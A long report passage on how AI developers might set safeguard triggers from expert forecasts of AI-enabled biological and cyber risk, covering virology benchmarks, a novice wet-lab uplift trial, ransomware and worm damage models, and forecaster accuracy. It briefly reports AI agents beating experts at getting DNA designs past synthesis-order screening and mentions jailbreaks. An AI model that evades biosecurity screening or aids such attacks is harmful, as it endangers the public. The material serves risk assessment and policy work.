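The troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, built with support from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong but leave out explicitly hazardous material. The test therefore measures "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability", in the words of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam's developers used only the text-only questions. The other 172 of the 279 questions require images, so Beam's score covers less than two-fifths of the test. A trigger tied to the test would have to specify whether it uses all the questions or only the text-only ones.

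The threshold in the 2025 study was the performance of the best of five teams of virologists. Once the Forecasting Research Institute saw how much risk the experts attached to this threshold, it ran a baselining study with SecureBio to measure human performance for comparison with the models. OpenAI's o3 model, as of April 2025, already matched the top team, which the median respondent had expected only after 2030. The institute thought it likely that models had also met a second threshold, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats. The experts had mostly expected the capabilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040, an example of a wider tendency among forecasters to underestimate AI progress.

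The panel had identified a capability that it considered dangerous but misjudged its arrival date by at least five years. A developer that had promised to begin work on safeguards two years before the panel's median date would have started in 2029 at the earliest, almost four years after a model with the capability reached the public. A trigger set at a low probability might have done better, though with more false alarms, because a panel whose median date is after 2030 could still assign, say, a 10% chance by 2026.

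The panel's list of capabilities would have been more useful than its dates. If the developer had promised to add safeguards once a model matched the top team, the trigger would have fired in spring 2025, provided someone had already measured the team's score. That trigger would have given no lead time, but the developer could get some by setting it at a lower score, such as an average virologist's, and testing every new model against it.

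The later survey casts doubt on the size of the increase as well as its timing. Parry and colleagues collected its forecasts after August 2025, by which time the institute had announced that models had matched the top team. If the first panel's conditional forecast was right, the risk for 2028 should by then have been about 1.5%. The median forecaster in the later survey put it at 0.3%, even though the question was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two panels had different members, and some of the later forecasters may not have known about the result or may have expected safeguards to contain the danger. Still, a developer with a trigger at 1% would have had to act if it combined the old conditional forecast with the new test result, but not if it asked a new panel.

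### What the panel expected of safeguards

The institute also asked the experts how much safeguards would reduce the risk if AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus. In the 50% case, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% without further safeguards and 0.4% with them. Under these safeguards, AI companies would keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Major economies would also require sellers of synthetic nucleic acids (made-to-order DNA and RNA) to screen their customers and orders.

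On these medians, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline risk, and the safeguards lower the total by 0.85 points, equal to about nine-tenths of that increase. No single developer could credit its own safeguards with that reduction, because only governments can make screening compulsory and the panel assumed that the protections for models would apply to frontier models in general. If one company released the weights of a comparable model, an attacker could use that model instead. Screening would also prevent some attacks that involve no AI, so part of the reduction may be in the baseline risk.

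The strength of both measures has changed since the panel answered. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. In August 2026 the company cut the number of biology blocks on Fable by about 85% because too many harmless requests were setting them off, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It continued to block dual-use work, which has both peaceful and harmful applications, in fields such as virology and toxicology. The panel's 0.4% applies to "safeguards" of unspecified strictness, so a developer can't use it to judge whether such a change is acceptable.

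Screening may also be a weaker barrier than the panel supposed. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks that combine biology and software, one of which was to get DNA designs past the screening of orders. Every agent outperformed the median human expert on all three. Gaps in legal coverage are a further problem. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, recommends mandatory screening of all synthetic nucleic acid orders longer than 50 nucleotides, including private-sector orders, along with customer checks and compulsory reporting of customers who fail them. The panel's forecast assumed that such a requirement already existed.

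### The Active Site trial

The virology test measures how well people answer questions, but making a virus also requires hands-on laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether language models help novices with such work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

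Participants attended four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. They had a goal for each of five tasks but no protocols, and they chose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks represented the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing virus particles. Active Site used a harmless virus that cannot replicate on its own. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

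The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Five people in the internet group managed it (6.6%) and four in the group with language models (5.2%). The p-value was 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four. On single tasks, the figures in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* mostly favour the models:

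| Task | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The clearest benefit was in cell culture. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. In a pooled analysis of the tasks that they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

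The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one. Its planners had assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were so low that one or two people could change the result. At the internet group's success rate, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer whose trigger required statistically significant uplift would have missed a real effect of that size almost two times in three.

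### How well forecasters predicted the trial

Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Most expected the novices to do better than they did and the models to help more than they did:

| Median forecast of success at all three core tasks | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
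| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Biosecurity experts (30) | between the other groups | between the other groups | |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to both success rates, and the virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest away, perhaps because people with years of laboratory experience forget how hard it is to start without a teacher. But the groups were small, so the differences could be due to chance. Parry and colleagues found that the virologists' median forecast was 30% for the internet group, compared with 10% for everyone else (p = 0.179), and 40% for the group with models, compared with 20% (p = 0.065). The superforecasters' medians were 8.2% and 16.2%, compared with 20% (p = 0.727) and 40% (p = 0.239) for all the domain experts together. None of these differences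 is significant at the usual 0.05 level. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers, the three groups stayed in the same order in more than 75% of the draws, which is moderate support for that order.

The ranking also depends on what the forecast is for. A trigger for AI safeguards depends on uplift, which is measured by comparing success rates with and without AI. The virologists' medians imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, very close to the factor of 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks in their pooled analysis, although that estimate is uncertain. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. In percentage points, the virologists and superforecasters expected almost the same increase, 10 and 8 points respectively. The superforecasters' advantage was thus mainly in predicting how badly novices would do in general, so a developer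 could not conclude from this trial that they are better judges of what AI adds.

The trial's forecasters expected too much from models at the laboratory bench. The panel in the 2025 study had made the opposite error, expecting models to take years longer than they did to match top virologists on a written test. A developer therefore cannot correct a panel's biological forecasts simply by moving them all towards greater danger.

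### How the result changed estimates of risk

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also examined the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, and found that their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Ten of the 15 were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists.

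These changes are modest, given that the result surprised most of the forecasters. One reason may be that "human-caused" covers accidental laboratory releases as well as attacks, and the trial had little bearing on accidents by professionals. The forecasters also lowered their estimates of how many novices could complete a full procedure for making a virus, and they lowered these much more than their estimates of outbreak risk, so they apparently did not regard novices' skills as the main source of that risk.

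The institute also asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of people with models succeeded at the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without. If half the participants succeeded, the estimate would be 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that the first panel gave for a world in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza.

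A developer that set its trigger at 1% would have had to act on the first panel's 1.5% forecast for a good score on the virology test, but not on a fivefold uplift in the laboratory. That order is hard to defend, because a demonstration that novices can do the work is stronger evidence of danger than a demonstration that a model can answer questions about it. The two panels differed, and forecasters may have inferred something about the speed of AI progress from the virology scenario but not from the laboratory scenario. Even so, anyone building a framework on several surveys should check that the numbers are consistent before attaching obligations to them.

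The forecasters did not expect a fivefold uplift soon. After they saw the 2025 result, their median forecast for the group with models was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if it repeated it in 2030. Three-quarters of them forecast 15% or less for 2030.

Newer evidence suggests that these forecasts may be too low. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It focused on DNA assembly, the one task at which the group with models did worse. Of the 60 people in that group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. But many had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both suitable pieces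 and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of the group succeeded.

If those 12 successes all came from the 29 who had started correctly, the success rate at the bench was 41%, compared with 21% by the original count. At that rate, about 25 of the 60 would have succeeded if the models had led them all to start correctly. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more skilful. Still, it suggests that the novices were held back by bad advice from the models as well as by a lack of practice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to poorly written prompts.

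### From a benchmark to an epidemic

A benchmark score justifies a safeguard trigger only if people can extract the model's knowledge, turn it into laboratory work, and complete every step of an attack. Some people must also want to try, and an attempt must sometimes cause an epidemic. Researchers have tested only the earlier conditions.

The best evidence that novices can draw on a model's knowledge comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology tasks done on a computer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 0.277 on average, compared with 0.051 for novices with only the internet. Across all the tasks, the researchers describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate. That figure appears to be an odds ratio, as accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The exception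 was a set of long-form virology questions, on which novices scored 0.582 without models and 0.534 with them. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that does well on a benchmark will also help novices do well on it.

The Active Site trial tested the next link, from knowledge to laboratory work, and found it much weaker. Scientists disagree about why. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people gain from practice and find hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire, but argue that novices can learn basic techniques within weeks and that many procedures tolerate mistakes. The trial offers some support for this. More than half of the novices without models succeeded at cell culture, which the organisers had expected to be difficult because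 people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Far fewer assembled DNA or produced the virus, but they had only eight weeks.

An attacker might also need less skill if machines did the work. In three laboratory experiments, Liu and colleagues ran scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a liquid-handling robot, which correctly assembled DNA. Developers have begun to test for this kind of automation. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes how an outside group measured how much of a simulated laboratory procedure with harmless organisms GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. A simulation leaves out much of what went wrong for the novices in 2025. OpenAI similarly warned, when it introduced a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* in November 2026, that benchmarks built from charts and images selected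 for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday experiments.

The comparison with human experts, on which the 2025 threshold depended, is becoming less useful. Donoughe points out in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that once models outperform the best scientists, experts can no longer write the test questions and supply the right answers. SecureBio has built a harder benchmark on which experts score below 15%, and is working on tests in which models predict the results of new experiments. A panel today could not forecast when models will match top virologists, because they already do. Its organisers would need a new threshold and new evidence on how that threshold relates to harm.

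Nobody has tested the whole path to an attack. Participants in the Active Site trial did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately. They were also novices, and people with some training may gain more. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists would mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. The first public cases of concern, five that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, all involved scientists who had used Claude for worrying research (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). Five cases from one company are too few to estimate how many people would attempt an attack.

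Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, quantified each step in one type of attack, an attempt by an individual or very small group to start an epidemic. The model has six parameters, including how many people could make a virus, how many of them would try in a given year, and how often an attempt would spread. Righetti, later a senior author of the Active Site trial, estimated that the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1% if AI passed two thresholds. In a randomised trial, models would have to enable an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza, and an expert panel would have to judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

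The influenza threshold is specific enough to serve as a trigger, and the Active Site result can be compared with it. The observed difference was slightly negative, but the upper end of the trial's 95% interval was 2.62 times the internet group's success rate. That would be a success rate of about 17%, an increase of nearly 11 percentage points, so the trial does not quite rule out uplift of the size that Righetti considered dangerous. The trial also used a harmless virus that is easier to make than influenza.

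Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, without waiting for a second trial, that the model had reached the lower of the company's two weapons thresholds but not the higher one. The lower threshold concerns help for people with basic training. This judgment is hard to reconcile with the 7% forecast for a repeat of the trial in 2026, which is barely above what novices achieved in 2025 with the internet alone. Repeating the trial with current models would show whether Anthropic is being cautious or the forecasters have again underestimated AI.

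They would learn much less from it about the last links. Panellists can consult decades of incident data on cyberattacks, but Anterola and colleagues note that biology has no comparable data, because the rate of attempted sophisticated attacks is effectively zero. Righetti assumed that about 20% of attacks would grow into an epidemic (plausible range 10% to 40%) and that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people (100,000 to 10 million). Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave similar but somewhat lower figures, with the annual risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. The uncertainty around these estimates is much larger than the difference between them. Righetti's 90% interval for the risk after AI passes both thresholds runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the reviewers' runs from 0.1% to 3.3%, so a trigger at 1% would lie well inside both.

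## Expert estimates of AI-enabled cyber risk

Experts estimating how much AI adds to cyber risk can start from victims' reports and security firms' statistics. They still have to use their own judgment to estimate AI's contribution, because no data link a model's test scores to the damage attackers do with its help.

### From a benchmark score to yearly damage

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has developed a method that converts a model's test results into expected damage in dollars. Murray and colleagues describe the method's six steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to nine kinds of attack.

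The researchers first choose a scenario, which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. They prefer common, realistic scenarios in which they expect AI to help. In one of the nine scenarios, criminal groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees using ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. The groups break in through a flaw in a website or other internet-facing application. They also steal data and threaten to publish it.

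The second step is to split the scenario into four factors: the number of groups, the attempts each group makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The researchers split the chance of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 goals that attackers pursue during an intrusion. They include a goal only if failing at it would end the attack.

Third, they estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. For the ransomware scenario, they put the chance of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones, as follows:

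| Stage of the attack | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Mapping the network | 85% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% |
| Collecting data | 90% |
| Controlling the malware remotely | 90% |
| Sending the data out | 85% |
| Encrypting files | 80% |
| All nine stages | 6.4% |

With 10 groups, 200 attempts per group a year, a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million of damage per success, the baseline risk is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

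Some of these inputs are very uncertain. The researchers' range for the number of groups runs from 1 to 40. They estimated the number of attempts in three ways, getting 150 from the work ten people could do, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the income a group would need to keep going. They settled on 200. The researchers got 350 by assuming that about 10% of attempts succeed. At the model's own success rate of 6.4%, the same records would imply almost 550 attempts, which is above the top of their range, 500.

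The fourth step is to choose an indicator of what an AI model can do. SaferAI used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from hacking contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable programs. BountyBench uses real flaws for which companies paid the people who reported them. In the fifth step, experts estimate each factor again, assuming that attackers have unrestricted use of a model that can solve every task up to a given difficulty.

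These invented numbers show how experts' answers would change the total. Suppose experts think that a model that can solve a certain task would raise the chance of getting into the network from 60% to 75%, and the chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 80%. The whole attack's chance of success would then rise to 9.13%. If they also expect 12 groups and 250 attempts per group, the expected damage becomes 12 × 250 × 0.0913 × $0.8 million, or about $219 million a year. This is more than double the earlier total, although no single factor rises by more than a quarter.

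Experts give ranges as well as best guesses, so the last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. In each of many runs, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. The results form a distribution of possible yearly damage.

The mean of this distribution can be well above the product of the best guesses. For quantities such as the number of groups, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* is the lowest possible value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. If those values were 1, 10 and 40, the mean would be 13.5 groups.

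If the method worked, a regulator could set a limit on additional damage, such as $1 billion a year, and experts could work out which benchmark score corresponds to it. The developer would have to add safeguards once a model reached that score.

### The pilot of March 2025

SaferAI first tried the approach on a single step of an attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware for an attack on a large US company. They told the experts that the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

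The experts then considered five increasingly difficult Cybench tasks. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the attackers' chance of success if that task was the hardest one the attackers' model could solve. They put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench.

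The wide range at the top came largely from a split between two discussion groups. On the fourth task, discussion reduced the differences within each group but widened the gap between them. The three experts in one group answered 55%, 40% and 60% before talking, and 60%, 55% and 60% afterwards. The two experts in the other group began at 35% and 32% and both ended at 33%.

Some experts argued that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Others thought that contest tasks are tidy and isolated, while real malware has to work in a messy environment. Because they disagreed about what the benchmark measures, a higher score would not resolve the disagreement. Murray and colleagues concluded that adding more contest-style tasks would not resolve it either, and recommended measuring uplift directly.

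The pilot was also small and quick, with seven experts answering every question and 15 minutes allowed per task. The researchers discarded the answers of two people who had misread what they were asked. Some participants said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty led them to raise their estimate each time.

### Nine attack models and their simulated experts

For the December 2025 report, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked only on the ransomware scenario. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, a full set was 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and a reason. The experts answered twice, with a discussion led by superforecasters in between. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

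The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as how many groups would attack, and disagreed more as tasks became harder. Some argued that technical skill isn't what keeps newcomers out of the ransomware business. LockBit, a large ransomware operation, asked would-be partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and AI does not help with that. Others thought newcomers could work alone, using old ransomware code that is freely available.

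Some experts also appear to have made slips. One gave a figure for the AI case that was a third of the baseline, apparently without having looked at the latter. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty. Because the simulation draws equally on nine experts, each of these two supplies a ninth of the results.

SaferAI lacked the resources to repeat the same process for the other eight scenarios, so it used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible ones. SaferAI also ran the simulation on the ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with those of the human experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower.

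Differences of that size compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the simulated experts put the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage per attack each 70% below the human figures, their total would be less than 3% of the human total (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates. Nobody knows which estimates are closer to the truth. If the human experts are right, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

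In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs, where the simulated experts predicted that AI would help write personalised emails and gather information about victims. Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline's, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average, so the fall is partly a by-product of the method.

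The simulated experts' estimates of the number of attempts per attacker changed only a little with AI. In the small-company ransomware scenario, their most likely estimate rose from a baseline of 200 attempts per group to about 215 with the AI of late 2025, and to about 250 with AI that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks. Their stated reason was that more attacks would raise the risk of getting caught. The number of attempts per attacker was not the main source of the increase in risk in any of the nine scenarios.

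Their results for the same scenario show how uncertain the totals are:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Models that solve the hardest benchmark tasks used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The two ranges overlap almost completely. A $1 billion trigger would lie inside both, so the developer's obligation would depend on whether the rule used the most likely value, the mean or some percentile. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions for now and consider them more useful for comparisons, such as finding which stage of an attack AI helps most.

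Turning a score into an input for the model also takes some improvisation. One AI system had solved five BountyBench tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. The method needs a single cut-off, so the researchers added up the ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks. But it had failed most of those 14 and solved three much harder ones.

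### Asking for the total directly

One critic doubted that all this detail makes the total more accurate. He would instead tell cybersecurity experts everything testers have learned about a new model and ask how much damage it will do in a year. The experts could then allow for effects that SaferAI's models leave out by treating the factors as independent and holding defences fixed. For instance, more criminals will attack if attacks become more profitable, and companies will spend more on defence if they lose more money.

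SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. If an organiser asks about total damage, two experts may picture different attacks without realising it. The researchers pointed to older studies in which splitting a question had improved the estimates, though they accepted that the finding might not apply here. Splitting the question also lets readers see where the risk comes from and dispute individual estimates. But the researchers did not know whether better answers to the narrow questions would still produce a better overall estimate when multiplied together, and they would like to ask experts both the narrow questions and the overall one.

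The critic doubted that easier agreement is an advantage. If experts agree on every factor but would give very different totals, they must disagree with the structure that the organisers chose, and the method does not reveal that disagreement. This matters for a trigger because a developer could influence the result by choosing the structure. Asking the same panel to estimate the total directly takes comparatively little effort, and a large gap between the two answers would be a reason to examine the model before anyone relies on it.

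### Checking cyber and biological forecasts

SaferAI's ransomware model implies 2,000 attempts and 128 successful attacks a year without AI. If AI doubled the success rate, another 128 companies a year would suffer a successful attack, and anyone counting these attacks would soon notice the increase.

Forecasts of biological risk are harder to check against events than forecasts of cyber risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast a 0.3% yearly risk of a major epidemic, rising to 1.5% in a world with more capable AI. The chance of seeing no major epidemic in ten years is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one, so a decade without one would hardly help anyone choose between the two forecasts.

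Cyber forecasts are also harder to check than the ransomware example suggests, because nobody has a full count of attacks. Attackers do not publish their failures, and companies often keep quiet to protect their reputations. The available totals are too broad to reveal a change in one kind of attack. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion for yearly global cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The $102 million in the ransomware scenario is 0.02% of the central figure, so even a tenfold increase would go unnoticed in the total.

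Murray and colleagues suggest a rougher test, which is to review a set of risk models if it predicts ten times the baseline damage but yearly estimates of harm don't change. This test can expose a large error, but only after the year has ended, so it is better suited to correcting the next forecast than to deciding when to add safeguards.

Cyber estimates also go out of date quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55% in the autumn of 2025. Once models solve nearly all of a benchmark's tasks, it can't distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one, and experts have to make new estimates using a harder one.

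Criminals and defenders change their behaviour too. The ransomware group Cl0p used to steal its victims' data and encrypt their files, but now it often only steals data, so a model that requires encryption no longer describes many of its attacks. According to surveys by the security firm Sophos, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. With a drop of that size, total payments could fall even if the number of attacks rose substantially.

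### Forecasts of cybercrime losses and a state attack

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to forecast the losses from cyber-enabled crime that victims report to the FBI. These had risen from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The panellists gave one set of forecasts for a world in which AI progresses slowly until 2030 and another for a world in which it progresses rapidly. The median expert's answers were:

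| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts expected losses in 2031 to be about 52% higher in the rapid world. They gave a one-in-four chance that losses in that world would be at least $93 billion.

The median expert forecast for 2031, even with rapid AI progress, is below the recent trend. Losses doubled in the three years to 2025. If they kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $42 billion in 2028 and $84 billion in 2031. The experts may have expected better defences, or they may have underestimated a trend that was already visible. The FBI's figure for 2026 will provide the first check on these forecasts.

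One advantage of basing a safeguard trigger on the FBI figure is that no AI company produces it. But the figure is available only after the losses occur, and it does not separate crimes involving AI from other crimes. It would also miss much of what developers worry about, such as an attack on a power grid, which might do great harm but add little to the crimes that victims report. Many panellists expected the growth to come from deception, such as faked video and personalised messages, which a benchmark of software flaws does not measure.

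In December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting site that has since closed, asked whether an AI-enabled cyber-attack attributed to a state actor would hit critical infrastructure in a G20 country and cause significant disruption before July 1, 2026 (*Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption*, 2025). The site received 327 forecasts from 67 people. The final crowd forecast was 4%, and the question resolved as "did not happen".

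The crowd's Brier score on that final forecast is 0.0016, which is nearly perfect. The score is weak evidence of the crowd's skill, because almost all of the period had already passed without a qualifying attack and a low probability was easy to give. The forecast at the start would have mattered more to a developer that needed months to prepare.

A two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could count as disruption. For the question to resolve "yes", though, credible reports also had to say that the attack made substantial use of AI, and a government, a security firm or a similar body had to link it to a state. The question would have resolved "no" if criminals had used AI to shut down a hospital for a week, or if the attackers' use of AI had stayed secret. A trigger tied to this question would therefore have depended on what investigators discovered and chose to publish.

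### A study of computer worms

Large cyber catastrophes are rare, and for them cyber's advantage over biology mostly disappears. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied one type in detail: worms, which are malware that spreads from machine to machine by itself. They estimate that two worms released in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively, and that a worse version of either could have done about $100 billion.

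The history of these worms suggests watching for the ability to develop what Halstead and Righetti call elite exploits, which are ways of breaking into widely used software that need no action by the victim and give the attacker extensive control. Both worms relied on elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploits in April 2017, and within two months other attackers had used them in both worms. Halstead and Righetti conclude that developing such exploits is much harder than the rest of the work, so a model that could do it would remove the main obstacle.

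They derived a capability threshold from this. A model reaches it if a study finds that access to the model enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time effort. They and the Forecasting Research Institute then asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters how much the risk would rise if models reached the threshold by the end of 2025 and anyone could download them without safeguards. Between 17 and 21 people answered each round.

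The median estimated chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The paper's own model, which multiplies attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage, gave an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year from the first major attack alone.

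In this rare case, researchers estimated the same danger both in parts and as a whole, and the results agreed to within about a factor of ten. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the respondents had already read an earlier version of the researchers' report. They also disagreed widely about some of the parts, including how willing states would be to release a worm.

A panel could use the study to decide where to set a trigger, but its forecast dates would have been a poor guide to timing. The median expert expected models to reach the threshold in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Anthropic's Mythos model, completed in 2026, was much better at writing exploits than its predecessors. Halstead and Righetti don't think the threshold has been met, since no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available when they wrote. But they find it hard to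 rule out that an equally capable model without those safeguards would meet it, and they now consider the forecasts conservative.

To gain lead time, a developer would have to act on an earlier sign, such as the first elite exploit that a model develops with expert help, instead of waiting for the study that the threshold describes. The hackers' work alone would take three months, and if they succeeded, the model would already have the ability.

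The survey also covered two ways of reducing the risk. A developer could keep the model private and protect it with refusals and defences against jailbreaks, or it could give trusted defenders four months with the unrestricted model before releasing it to everyone. The median respondent expected each measure to help, compared with an unprotected release, but respondents disagreed considerably about how much. Several doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders to fix what they found. Others pointed out that safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, the group whose uplift the threshold measures.

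## How accurate outside forecasters have been about AI

The panel on biological risk expected models to match top virologists at least five years later than they did. That one error could be chance, but since 2022 forecasters have made many other predictions about AI with specific dates, and the outcomes of a good number are now known.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and domain experts, answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which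 was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Both groups were too slow on AI. The institute calculated what probability each had given to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
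| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
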